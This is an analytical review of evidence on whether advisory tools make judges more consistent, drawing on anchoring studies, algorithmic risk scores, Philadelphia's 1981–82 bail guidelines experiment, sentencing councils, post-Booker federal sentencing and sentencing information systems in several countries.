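| Effect size (*d*) | Anchor against no anchor | High anchor against low anchor |
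|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Journals tend to publish striking results and reject weak ones, and correcting for this publication bias removed about a third of the anchoring effect. The professionals anchored slightly less than lay people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Irrelevant anchors, such as awards in unrelated cases or numbers that people were legally required to disregard, still had a clear effect.

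The dice result is less secure than this general pattern. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that goes beyond law, finds that anchoring remains large after extensive correction for publication bias, but that it is reduced or absent when the number is random or when people have an incentive to be accurate. Judges in real cases have strong reasons to take care, so experiments may overstate how far an arbitrary number would move them. A court's benchmark is not arbitrary, though, and people have good reason to give it some weight. The dice experiment shows that a number can influence judges without carrying information, but it is a poor guide to how much a real benchmark would affect them.

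This literature also does not measure consistency directly. Bystranowski and colleagues analyzed the size of awards and sentences, and excluded one study because it measured the variability of awards instead. Their figures allow a rough calculation for the case in which judges see different numbers. If half of the judges see a high anchor and half a low one, and the corrected effect of 0.62 applies, the variance of their sentences would be about 10% higher than if they had all seen the same anchor. A common anchor would avoid this extra spread, but it would not necessarily narrow the existing spread. In a study of mock jurors that Englich cites, Robbennolt and Studebaker found that a high cap on punitive damages made awards both larger and more variable than no cap.

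### Advice before or after a provisional decision

In the German trials that Englich studied, the prosecutor demands a sentence before the defense lawyer recommends one. Englich reports that defense lawyers move their own recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing, and suggests that defendants might do better if the defense spoke first. The same question of timing applies to an algorithm's advice, which a judge can read with the file or only after writing down a provisional sentence.

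A benchmark can affect a sentence more if the judge sees it before making a provisional decision. Suppose a judge who would give 36 months without help sees a benchmark of 24 months and deliberately gives it a weight of 0.3. If the judge sees the benchmark after making a provisional decision, the final sentence is 32.4 months. If the judge sees it first, anchoring may already have shaped what the judge regards as his or her own view. If anchoring moves that view a quarter of the way to the benchmark, from 36 months to 33, the same deliberate weight gives a sentence of 30.3 months.

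| | Advice after a provisional decision | Advice before it |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reports as his or her own view | 36 | 33 |
| Final sentence | 32.4 | 30.3 |
| Weight calculated from the reported view | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Actual weight | 0.3 | 0.475 |

The combined weight follows from multiplying what remains of the judge's original view at each step:

actual weight = 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.475

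A judge who saw the advice first would honestly report giving it a weight of 0.3, and nothing in the court's records would contradict this. Detecting the extra influence requires a comparison with judges who formed a view without seeing the advice.

For three judges who would otherwise give 12, 24 and 36 months, showing a 24-month benchmark first reduces the variance from 96 to 26, compared with 47 if it comes afterward. Showing it first is therefore better for consistency, but it also increases the harm from a mistaken benchmark. If the benchmark were 12 months, the judges' average sentence would fall from 24 months to 18.3 if they saw it first, and to 20.4 if they saw it afterward.

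The quarter in this example is an assumption, and the real figure could be larger or close to zero. The example also assumes the deliberate weight stays constant, but a judge who has written down 36 may feel committed to it and give later advice too little weight.

### Experiments with advice about defendants

Two laboratory experiments from 2019 tested how people who were not judges respond to an algorithm's predictions about defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found people changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

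Whether seven changes in every 100 cases shows little influence depends on how often the advice contradicted the person's first prediction. If it did so in 35 of those cases, people would have given way in a fifth of their disagreements, compared with seven-tenths if it did so in only ten. People who have already committed to a prediction may also be less swayed by advice than people who see it at the start.

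Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than a control group who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. They could have matched the algorithm by copying it every time, so their departures from its advice made their predictions worse on balance. On average, then, they relied on the advice too little. The advice also had different effects by race for high-risk defendants. In a later laboratory study, summarized in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), Green and Chen found that risk scores can change how much people care about risk compared with other aims. A judge might therefore check every fact and still jail more people, because the score made danger seem like the main question.

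Studies of mistaken advice come closest to testing for automation bias, but their results conflict. Lee and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. They also cite De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who found that workers screening calls to a child welfare hotline followed the recommendation less often when the score they were shown was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The hotline study is more relevant to judges because the workers were professionals making real decisions and had information about the family besides the score. Judges are usually in a similar position, though one with a long list of hearings may have less time to consider the other information.

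More recent work has compared AI advice with a judge's. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, ran two online experiments, each with about 1,700 Japanese adults. Participants imagined serving in Japan's lay judge system, in which citizens and professional judges decide sentences together. In one case, a woman had strangled her violent husband in his sleep. Participants read that the judge favored prison and the AI favored a suspended sentence, or the reverse, and then placed their own decision on an eight-point scale.

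Participants showed no preference for the AI or the judge as an adviser, even where the defendant's circumstances called for sympathy. But the two advisers always disagreed and no group decided without advice, so equal influence and no influence would have produced the same result. The experiment therefore shows that these participants did not trust the AI less than the judge, but not that either adviser changed their minds. Professional judges may respond differently, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe research on decision aids in law as in its infancy.

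### Two scores for the same applicant

The clearest recent test with working professionals comes from university admissions. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that had stopped requiring standardized test scores and wanted another way to draw admissions officers' attention to strong applicants. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, and each scored every applicant from 1 to 10.

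The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73%. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. This let them test the effect of a more favorable score without deliberately giving anyone a worse assessment than the evidence supported.

Admission rates rose steadily with the score on the screen, but this doesn't show that officers relied on it. Good applicants tend to get both high scores and offers, so the pattern would appear even if no officer looked at the scores. The random assignment separates the effect of the displayed score from the applicant's quality. When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing officers the higher score raised the estimated probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce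 consistently larger effects. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in question were admitted, so a one-point increase would have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore can't exclude an influence that applicants would care about. In 45% of the disagreements, the scores differed by a single step on the ten-point scale, so the experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. It also had no group without scores, so it doesn't show whether introducing them changed anything.

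The result applies only partly to courts. It shows that experienced professionals with a full file do not automatically carry the arbitrary differences between two models into their decisions. If judges behaved this way, a court could switch between equally accurate risk tools without making decisions much less consistent. But the university presented its score as a guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. Admissions officers faced no obvious penalty for disagreeing with the score, whereas a judge who releases someone against advice may have to explain the decision or answer for it later. Admission is also a yes-or-no decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a suggested 24 months would pull a sentence toward 24.

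The method is easier to apply to courts than the result. A court with two equally accurate tools could randomly choose which tool's assessment a judge sees. If outcomes varied with the tool, the court would know that defendants' liberty depended partly on which tool it bought.

### What overrides can prove

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on advice. They cite frequent overrides, signs that the influence of Virginia's risk scores faded over time, and a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment with 1,891 cases. In the trial, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the rates of mistaken releases and detentions did not differ significantly from those in cases where the judge had no recommendation.

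The comparison with unaided decisions is much stronger evidence than the 70%. Lee and colleagues report that, in the same trial, providing the assessment had little overall effect on decisions, so the judges would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway. That makes widespread automation bias in that court unlikely. Smaller problems are still possible, because the advice may have corrected judges in some cases and misled them in others, leaving an average effect near zero. A different court might also respond differently to a more persuasive tool.

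Frequent overrides are weak evidence by themselves that judges ignore advice, especially for sentence lengths. Suppose a judge who would have given 36 months sees a recommendation of 12 and gives 28.8. The court records an override, even though the advice shortened the sentence by more than seven months. If the judge did this in every case, the override rate would be 100% and the weight of advice would be 0.3. Low override rates, on the other hand, can overstate the influence of advice, because people may exercise their discretion elsewhere. In fieldwork cited by Lee and colleagues, Brayne and Christin found that police and court staff who adopt algorithmic tools tend to move their discretion to less visible parts of their work.

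Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from short written cases rather than real ones. Englich cites analyses of court files in which judges' sentences closely follow prosecutors' demands. But prosecutors read the same files and know what judges usually give, so the two numbers would be close even without anchoring. Errors in calculating sentencing guidelines provide a better test. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used such errors, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count that study among those that found evidence consistent with anchoring in real cases.

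The two positions are easier to reconcile because their evidence comes largely from different kinds of decisions. The evidence against over-reliance comes mainly from risk tools, where the judge often chooses between options such as release and detention. The evidence for anchoring comes from damages and prison terms, where seeing any number can shift the answer a little. A judge could resist advice on bail and still move toward a suggested sentence. When a system recommends a number of months, some anchoring is likely even among judges who regularly depart from the recommendation, although the size of the effect in real courts is uncertain.

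Selective adherence can occur without anchoring or automation bias. Suppose a system recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two groups, whose cases are otherwise alike. If a judge follows the advice for 90 defendants in one group and 60 in the other, the overall adherence rate is 75%. The judge has thought about each case and rejected a quarter of the recommendations, but has still treated the two groups differently on the same advice. Albright found this pattern in Kentucky. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges there replaced the recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

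Selective departures can also reduce a disparity. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Following the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers' own judgment narrowed it to 9%. To tell these situations apart, a court has to compare override rates between groups that received the same recommendation in similar cases and check whether the facts that prompted the overrides were legally relevant.

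## Did advisory guidelines make judges more consistent?

The closest test of this question with real judges took place in Philadelphia in 1981 and 1982. Eight judges chosen at random set bail with the help of written guidelines, while eight others set it in the usual way. Like a computer's recommendations, guidelines can turn past decisions into a suggested outcome for each type of case. The criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran the experiment and described it in the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984).

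### How the Philadelphia guidelines worked

Goldkamp and Gottfredson first analyzed 4,800 earlier bail decisions by the city's Municipal Court judges and found that judges often set very different amounts of cash bail for similar defendants. A committee of judges then worked with them on a remedy. The judges picked one of three draft models that combined the factors they usually relied on with statistical predictors of trouble (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1985, *Policy Guidelines for Bail*).

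The resulting grid had 15 rows and 5 columns. The rows ranked criminal charges by severity, based on how the judges had treated each charge in the past. The columns sorted defendants by risk, using a points score built from factors that had predicted missed court dates and new arrests in Philadelphia.

The guidelines suggested release without payment in 36 of the 75 cells, a range of cash bail in 27, and a choice between release without payment and a low cash bail in the other 12. The committee set the ranges by starting from past averages and adjusting them in light of missed court dates, new arrests and time spent in jail. For the most serious charges, the range was $2,000 to $7,500 in the lowest risk group and $3,000 to $10,000 in the highest. Defendants had to pay only 10% of their bail to go home.

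Judges could depart from the suggestion, but the worksheet asked them to give a reason. They gave none in 35% of their departures. The most common reasons they did give were the defendant's criminal record, history of court appearances and type of charge, all of which the grid already took into account. Some judges may have counted these facts twice or thought the grid gave them too little weight.

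The researchers randomly assigned judges rather than defendants, because a judge who had used the grid in one case would still remember it when deciding the next case without it. Each judge contributed 120 cases, 20 from each of Pennsylvania's six grades of crime, from third-degree misdemeanors to first-degree felonies. Each group had 960 cases.

The control judges received some advice too. As usual, court staff recommended whether to release each defendant without payment, but not how much cash bail to set. The experiment therefore compares a detailed grid with a simpler recommendation. The guideline judges were under some pressure to cooperate. They had not volunteered, and the court's president judge, who supported the project, discussed the grid with them during the experiment. Two of the eight had served on the committee that designed the grid.

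After the experiment, one guideline judge said he had decided his cases without the grid and only then checked whether his decisions fit. Goldkamp and Gottfredson dropped him from the analysis, leaving 840 guideline cases. Excluding him makes the grid look somewhat better than it would in practice, since any court that adopts optional advice will have judges who don't use it. The researchers report that including him makes no marked difference.

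### More decisions within the suggested range

The guideline judges' decisions fell within the suggested range 76% of the time. The control judges had never seen the grid, but 57% of their decisions would have fallen within its range, so about three-quarters of the apparent adherence would have occurred anyway. The excluded judge's decisions fell within the range 59% of the time, close to the control judges' rate. Including him would lower the guideline judges' figure to about 74%.

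The grid made the most difference where it suggested cash bail. In those cases, 65% of the guideline judges' decisions fell within the suggested range, compared with 38% of the control judges'. The rates were closer where the grid suggested release without payment, at 84% and 71%. This is what one would expect if the suggested amounts influenced decisions, because the control judges had a recommendation about release but none about amounts.

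Overall, the two groups were about equally strict. Both released 44% of defendants without payment, and 27% of defendants in each group spent more than a day in jail. But when the guideline judges required cash, they set lower amounts, with a median of $1,500 compared with $2,000.

Goldkamp and Gottfredson measured consistency by how widely bail varied among defendants charged with the same grade of crime, counting release without payment as $0. They mainly used the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the amounts. This range was similar with and without the grid for misdemeanors, but for felonies it was about half as wide or less with the grid.

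| Charge | Group | Median bail | Interquartile range | Range divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-degree felony | Guideline | $500 | $950 | 1.9 |
| | Control | $650 | $1,850 | 2.8 |
| Second-degree felony | Guideline | $1,500 | $2,500 | 1.7 |
| | Control | $1,600 | $4,800 | 3.0 |
| First-degree felony | Guideline | $3,000 | $3,650 | 1.2 |
| | Control | $4,050 | $9,350 | 2.3 |

The variance of all bail amounts was also more than twice as large in the control group.

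### Was bail more consistent or only lower?

When judges set lower bail, the amounts can vary less even if the judges are no more consistent. If every judge in a city cut every bail in half, the interquartile range would halve and the variance would fall by three-quarters, but the judges would disagree as much as before about which defendants deserved higher bail. Studies should therefore compare the spread with the typical bail amount.

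The last column of the table shows that comparison, and it still favors the grid. The most convincing evidence comes from second-degree felonies. The median was almost the same in both groups, so lower bail can't explain why the guideline judges' interquartile range was about half as wide.

The lower variance in the guideline group is much weaker evidence of consistency, because average bail was lower too. Counting releases as $0, it was $1,877 in the guideline group and $3,110 in the control group. If the guideline judges had only scaled down every bail in that proportion, the control group's variance would have been 2.75 times theirs, but it was only 2.15 times as large. The standard deviation divided by the mean was slightly higher in the guideline group, at 2.99 compared with 2.65.

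That last difference depends on a few extreme cases. The highest bail in each group was $100,000, and one such bail accounts for more than a third of the guideline group's variance. Without one $100,000 bail in each group, both ratios are about 2.5, so by this measure the grid made no difference to relative spread.

Goldkamp and Gottfredson also compared the variance in bail within the ten grid cells that had the most cases. The guideline judges had lower variance in eight cells, but their standard deviation divided by the average bail was lower in only five. This ratio is unreliable where nearly everyone is released without paying, because the average is then close to zero and a few cash bails can make the ratio very large. Two of the five cells where the ratio wasn't lower are probably examples, since their average bails were below $250.

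The researchers noted that the guideline judges' decisions were both more uniform and more skewed. The judges usually stayed close to the suggestion, but when they departed from it, they departed further. The interquartile range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the amounts, so it reflects the greater uniformity but not the large departures. A defendant with a typical felony charge could expect more predictable bail, but the grid offered less protection against an extreme amount.

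### Did the judges come closer to one another?

Bail can vary less among similar defendants even if the gap between harsh and lenient judges stays the same, because each judge might become more consistent from one case to the next. Goldkamp and Gottfredson published figures for each judge, which allow a rough comparison of the judges' average severity. Every judge handled the same mix of charges, so large differences between judges are unlikely to come from the caseload alone.

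| | Guideline judges (7) | Control judges (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment, lowest to highest judge | 36% to 61% | 28% to 62% |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 points | 11.8 points |
| In jail for more than a day, lowest to highest judge | 23% to 33% | 21% to 40% |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Median cash bail, lowest to highest judge | $850 to $2,800 | $1,000 to $3,250 |
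| Standard deviation | about $740 | about $760 |

The release rates suggest that the guideline judges were somewhat more consistent than the control judges. Six of the seven guideline judges released between 36% and 48% of defendants without payment, compared with two of the eight control judges. With 120 cases each, equally lenient judges' rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Rates in both groups varied more than that, and the control judges' rates varied the most.

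The difference in jail rates depends on one control judge, whose decisions led to jail for 40% of defendants. Without that judge, the control group's standard deviation falls to 3.1 points, slightly below the guideline group's. Median cash bails did not converge, and as a share of the average they were further apart with the grid.

With so few judges, none of these differences is statistically significant. The tests that Goldkamp and Gottfredson applied to the variance treat every case as independent, although 120 cases decided by one judge all reflect that judge's habits. The evidence that harsh and lenient judges moved closer together is therefore weaker than the evidence that similar defendants received more similar bail. The public dataset *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1985) contains the case records, so researchers could reanalyze them with methods that account for which judge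 decided each case.

### Similar bail, different chances of going home

Consistency can also be checked using the published totals. Suppose two defendants are drawn at random from the same zone of the grid, such as the zone where it suggests cash bail. In about 38% of such pairs, the control judges would have let one defendant go home without paying and required the other to post cash. For the guideline judges, the figure is about 29%.

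The improvement fits the earlier point that advice on yes-or-no decisions increases agreement when it matches the majority view. Where the grid suggested release without payment, control judges granted it in 72% of cases and guideline judges in 84%. Where it suggested cash, control judges required it in 79% of cases and guideline judges in 86%. Where the grid allowed either, both groups split almost evenly.

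The grid made the judges' decisions more alike, but defendants probably cared most about whether they went to jail, and the grid barely changed how consistent that was. By the same calculation, exactly one defendant would have spent more than a day in jail in 32% of control pairs and 31% of guideline pairs.

The likely reason is that judges set bail, but release depended on whether the defendant could pay it. In the guideline group, 35% of the people in jail had bail of $1,000 or less, so they needed at most $100 to leave, compared with 22% in the control group. The guideline judges set lower bail in felony cases but also released fewer felony defendants without payment, and these changes roughly canceled out. Among people charged with third-degree felonies, 36% spent more than a day in jail in the guideline group, compared with 24% in the control group. For all three grades of misdemeanor,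 the jail rate was lower in the guideline group.

The guidelines made bail more uniform but didn't clearly change how often released defendants skipped court or were rearrested. Among those released, 12.8% of the guideline group and 11.9% of the control group deliberately missed court, and police rearrested 9.8% and 10.8%, respectively.

The judges also did not seem to use the new information about risk. Charge severity and risk together explained 41% of the variance in the guideline judges' bail amounts (on a logarithmic scale) and 34% in the control judges'. Risk added about 6 percentage points in both groups. Goldkamp and Gottfredson suspected a flaw in the grid's design. The suggested amounts changed much more with the charge than with the risk group, so judges who stayed within the ranges had little chance to act on risk.

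The court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in the spring of 1982. Goldkamp and Vîlcicã (2009), in *Judicial discretion and the unfinished agenda of American bail reform*, follow the guidelines from the 1980s into the 2000s and argue that other bail reforms fell short because reformers had failed to involve judges.

### Advice from colleagues

Before computers could supply benchmarks, some federal courts had judges advise one another. In a sentencing council, several judges discuss a case, and the judge responsible for it then chooses the sentence without being bound by the others' views.

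Councils also let researchers measure disparity directly, because several judges propose a sentence for the same real defendant. Diamond and Zeisel (1975), in *Sentencing Councils*, found that the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn each removed about 10% of the disparity in the cases they heard. The change came between the discussion and the final sentence, so judges did move toward their colleagues, but not far. If every judge moved the same fraction of the way toward a shared average, a 10% reduction would mean a weight of advice of about 0.1 when disparity is measured as a distance, or about 0.05 when it is measured as a variance. Both are well below the 0.3 used in the earlier worked examples.

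One proposal was to require the judge to adopt the median of the recommended sentences. If three judges' views are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of the three has a variance about 55% lower than one judge's view. The colleagues' recommendations could therefore have made sentences much more consistent than they did, but judges who were free to ignore them made little use of them. A binding median would have made sentences more consistent by taking the decision away from the individual judge.

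The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) compared sentences before and after the councils began in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn, using Philadelphia, which had no council, as a rough check on national trends. It covered 8,520 cases from 1955 to 1969, involving five crimes, including auto theft and forgery. For each crime, it examined prison terms, periods of supervision and the share of defendants sent to prison.

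| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 8 |

The researchers had not expected any increases and suggested that how a council worked might explain its results. Chicago's judges tried to reach a consensus in a fairly large group, and probation staff sometimes gave them reports on past sentencing patterns. Brooklyn's three-judge council went through many cases quickly while other judges waited their turn, and nobody seemed concerned about disagreements. Hearing colleagues' views with no time to debate them may have made the Brooklyn judges more aware of their differences without resolving them.

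This explanation came after the results were known and rests on three courts, and the Federal Judicial Center called its findings tentative. The mix of cases may also have changed over more than a decade. Still, the two Brooklyn studies are compatible, because judges may have moved slightly toward their colleagues in the cases they discussed while sentences across the court grew further apart for other reasons. So a small improvement measured case by case doesn't guarantee that a court will become more consistent over the years.

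### Voluntary guidelines in the states

State sentencing guidelines are mainly either presumptive or voluntary. Presumptive guidelines require a judge to sentence within a set range unless there is a legally adequate reason to depart from it, while voluntary guidelines let the judge disregard the range. Many reformers doubted that voluntary guidelines could work, and early evaluations found no gain in uniformity.

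The question became urgent after two Supreme Court decisions, *Blakely v. Washington* (2004) and *United States v. Booker* (2005), undermined binding guidelines in many states and in the federal courts. *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely* (Pfaff, 2006) examined how much voluntary guidelines influence state trial judges. Pfaff concluded that voluntary guidelines are a workable alternative to binding ones, though somewhat less effective. They also appeared to reduce the influence of a defendant's race and sex on the sentence. He left open whether they work better than other options, such as jury sentencing or wider use of mandatory minimums.

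States that choose different guidelines are hard to compare because they also differ in their crimes, judges and politics. Alabama offers a more direct comparison because it tried both voluntary and presumptive guidelines. It introduced its first guidelines, which were voluntary, in 2006 and made them presumptive for some nonviolent offenses in 2013. In *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019) analyzed 221,934 sentences by 355 judges from 2002 to 2015. They used a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of the reform from general trends. This design compares the change in one group of cases with the change in another over the same period.

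Average sentences became about seven months shorter when the voluntary guidelines took effect. Edwards and colleagues report that introducing guidelines can reduce differences between judges and between racial groups, as well as sentence length. This is encouraging evidence from a whole state over many years. But as with lower bail in Philadelphia, the gap between judges in months could shrink just because sentences became shorter. It would show that judges agreed more only if it shrank by a larger percentage than the average sentence did.

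### Federal judges after Booker

The federal courts went in the opposite direction, from binding guidelines to advisory ones. The federal guidelines took effect in 1987, and judges had to follow them, with limited grounds for departure. In *Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to find facts that increased the sentence. The Court therefore made them advisory.

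The binding guidelines had probably narrowed the differences between judges. In a 1999 study, Hofer and his coauthors found that the judge's general severity accounted for about 2.3% of the variance in sentences in 1984 and 1985, before the guidelines, and about 1.2% a decade later. These shares are small because they leave out pattern noise and because most of the variance comes from differences between crimes.

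The best-known national estimate of how sentencing changed after *Booker* is by the legal scholar and economist Crystal Yang. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), she linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and compared judges within the same courthouse, where cases are randomly assigned. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.8 months longer than the average judge did. The difference rose to 5.9 months after further Supreme Court decisions in 2007 limited how closely appeals courts could review sentences. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the average gap between two randomly chosen judges grew from about 3.2 months to 6.7.

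This shows that advice was less effective than binding rules at keeping judges consistent. It doesn't show that the advice had no effect, which would require a comparison with judges who had no guidelines. Hofer and Yang measured the spread too differently for us to tell whether it returned to its pre-1987 level.

Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had sentenced under the binding version. Some of the remaining influence may therefore have come from habits that judges formed when they had to follow the guidelines. If so, it would weaken as those judges retired. Judges in a court where advice was optional from the start would not have such habits.

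Prosecutors also contributed to the differences in sentences. They can charge a crime that carries a mandatory minimum sentence, which binds the judge regardless of the guidelines. Yang found that prosecutors appeared to use such charges depending on which judge had the case. Two defendants who did the same thing could therefore face different minimum sentences before either judge had looked at the guideline range.

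## Does showing judges past outcomes bring courts closer together?

A sentencing information system shows judges what sentences courts have given in similar cases but, unlike a sentencing guideline, doesn't suggest an outcome. Canada, Scotland and New South Wales built such systems in the 1980s and 1990s, and the United States launched one for its federal judges in 2021. Accounts of these systems mostly cover whether judges liked and used them, not whether sentences became more consistent.

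### What the judge sees

The judge enters a few facts about the case, such as the offense and the defendant's record, and the system shows the sentences given in matching past cases. Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996), in *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, stress that the system gives no guidance on whether the new sentence should be above or below the average, or by how much. They suggest that a judge would probably want a good reason to go above the highest past sentence or below the lowest, but no rule requires one.

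How past sentences are displayed affects how much they can improve consistency. An average gives every judge the same number to move toward. A range puts pressure only on judges who would otherwise go outside it. If past sentences for a burglary run from 4 to 60 months, judges who favor 12, 24 and 36 months are all within the range, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The range also tends to widen over time, because a new case can extend it but never shrink it. A full distribution, usually a bar chart, shows judges where most sentences lie and how unusual their intended sentence would be.

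Judges often object that every case is unique. Tata and colleagues, following the criminologist Hood, reply that judges also rely on their experience, which would be useless if no two cases were comparable. Deciding which features make cases similar is harder. Most systems start from the legal name of the offense, but while designing Scotland's system, Tata and colleagues came to doubt that judges think mainly in those categories. A Canadian project on fraud therefore also recorded factors that judges considered relevant but the penal code left out.

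### How a finer definition changes the benchmark

In the earlier example of the 22-year-old first offender who breaks into a shop at night, suppose the database holds 60 shop burglaries and the judge narrows the search one feature at a time.

| Cases that count as similar | Number of cases | Average sentence (months) | Standard error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shop burglaries | 60 | 24 | 1.9 |
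| First offenders | 40 | 18 | 1.9 |
| First offenders under 25 | 12 | 15 | 3.5 |
| First offenders under 25 who stole less than $500 | 3 | 14 | 6.9 |

The standard error measures how much the average sentence would typically vary if different cases of the same kind had happened to come to court. It equals the standard deviation of the sentences divided by the square root of the number of cases. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 months for all shop burglaries and 12 months for each narrower group.

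Leaving out repeat offenders lowers the benchmark by six months, which makes sense because this man has no record. The last step is much less reliable because it leaves only three sentences, so one earlier judge's decision can more than double the benchmark. If the three sentences are 4, 8 and 30 months, the average is 14, but without the 30-month sentence it would be 6.

*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) gives a similar example from the appeals courts. A judge wants to know how often her court overturns decisions like the one before her, in a civil case where the plaintiff had no lawyer. Over ten years, the court has overturned 16% of decisions in such cases. When she searches using almost everything she knows about the case, she finds no matches. She drops two details and finds six cases, four of them overturned. She drops one more, whether the lower court published its opinion, and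 finds 231 cases, of which the court overturned 21. Her benchmark is 16%, 67% or 9%, depending on which details she includes.

Even a large database soon has few matching cases as more features are added. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of case, so 10,000 past cases would include only about ten of each kind on average. A statistical model can reduce this problem by also using cases that match only partly. For example, it can estimate the effect of a guilty plea from all burglaries and apply that estimate to a rare type of burglary.

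Letting judges choose their own search terms also weakens the benchmark's effect on consistency. Suppose two judges are sentencing the same shop burglar. One would give 36 months, searches for all shop burglaries and sees a benchmark of 24 months. The other would give 12 months, uses the narrowest search and sees 14. If each gives the benchmark a weight of 0.3, their sentences are 32.4 and 12.6 months, a gap of 19.8 months. Had both seen 24, the gap would have been 16.8 months. Judges could also keep changing the search until it supports the sentence they already prefer.

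### Canada, New South Wales and Scotland

The criminologist Anthony Doob helped design one of the earliest systems for showing judges past outcomes, which ran for six years in four Canadian provinces. By 1990 only Saskatchewan still used it, and the system there eventually held only appeal court decisions. Tata and colleagues recount that Doob thought judges had used it too little. Canadian judges had little interest in what other trial judges were doing and were not used to getting such information as numbers. They looked for authority to the appeal courts, and the system had no authority of its own.

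British Columbia ran a separate system from 1987 to 1992. Its information technology director later blamed its closure on high costs and on a failure to consult judges early enough, which left them feeling that the information was unhelpful. The researcher Schild criticized the system for recording too few features of each case, and noted that it soon ran out of matching cases because it did not rank features by importance. Tata and colleagues report no comparison of sentences before and after either Canadian system was introduced. If judges rarely consulted the systems, any effect on the spread of sentences was probably small.

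The system in New South Wales has lasted much longer. The state's Judicial Commission, which is chaired by the chief justice and also trains judges, began developing it in 1988. It combines sentencing statistics with legal texts and appeal judgments. Its statutory purpose is "assisting courts to achieve consistency in imposing sentences", according to Biscoe's *JIRS for Dummies*. By 1996, the commission was reporting that judges liked the system and logged in increasingly often, but Tata and colleagues found that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

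Login counts show that people opened the system, but not whether a judge opened it before choosing a sentence or changed the sentence afterward. People's approval of a system is even weaker evidence that they use it. *Information Provision and Court Performance* reports that 71% of court managers in Chile agreed that an online platform with statistics on their courts was useful, yet over 35% of them did not log in once in more than a year.

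In September 2018, New South Wales abolished suspended sentences, good behavior bonds and community service orders, and introduced new penalties in their place. The state's sentencing database now includes statistics on the new penalties, according to the Law Society Journal's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System*. But judges can no longer impose suspended sentences, so one from 2017 is hard to use as a benchmark. Biscoe reports that the database records more about the offense and the offender for environmental crimes than for other crimes, which allows closer comparisons but leaves fewer cases in each group.

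The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Research and sentencing* defines consistency as a uniform approach, in which judges apply settled principles to like cases. By that definition, two judges could be consistent and still give different sentences, so the commission might not regard a narrower spread of sentences as the right test of its system. But it is hard to check whether judges apply the same principles without comparing their sentences.

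Scotland's system began when the country's second most senior judge saw the New South Wales version at a conference and asked the University of Strathclyde for something similar. A feasibility study ran from 1993 to 1995. The judges of Scotland's High Court welcomed the system, according to The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system*. In November 1995 the courts began funding a version for up to 13 of the judges. Tata and colleagues, who built it, warned that, unlike in New South Wales, no public body had a direct interest in defending its budget. A decade later, the Sentencing Commission for Scotland (2006) examined consistency in the country's courts and recommended sentencing guidelines.

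### The American platform

The U.S. Sentencing Commission started its Judiciary Sentencing Information platform in 2021. The judge selects the guideline for the main crime, the offense level (a score for the crime's seriousness) and the defendant's criminal history category. In drug trafficking cases, the judge also selects the drug. The platform then shows national figures for the past five years: how sentences compared with the guideline range, what share of defendants went to prison, and the average and median prison term.

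The average is national, so it could help narrow the differences between federal districts, which an average of each court's own past sentences would leave in place. But the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* states that the figures are not a recommendation and that judges should consider them only after the guideline range. Average sentences for crimes such as drug trafficking have been well below the guideline minimum, so a judge may see two conflicting benchmarks.

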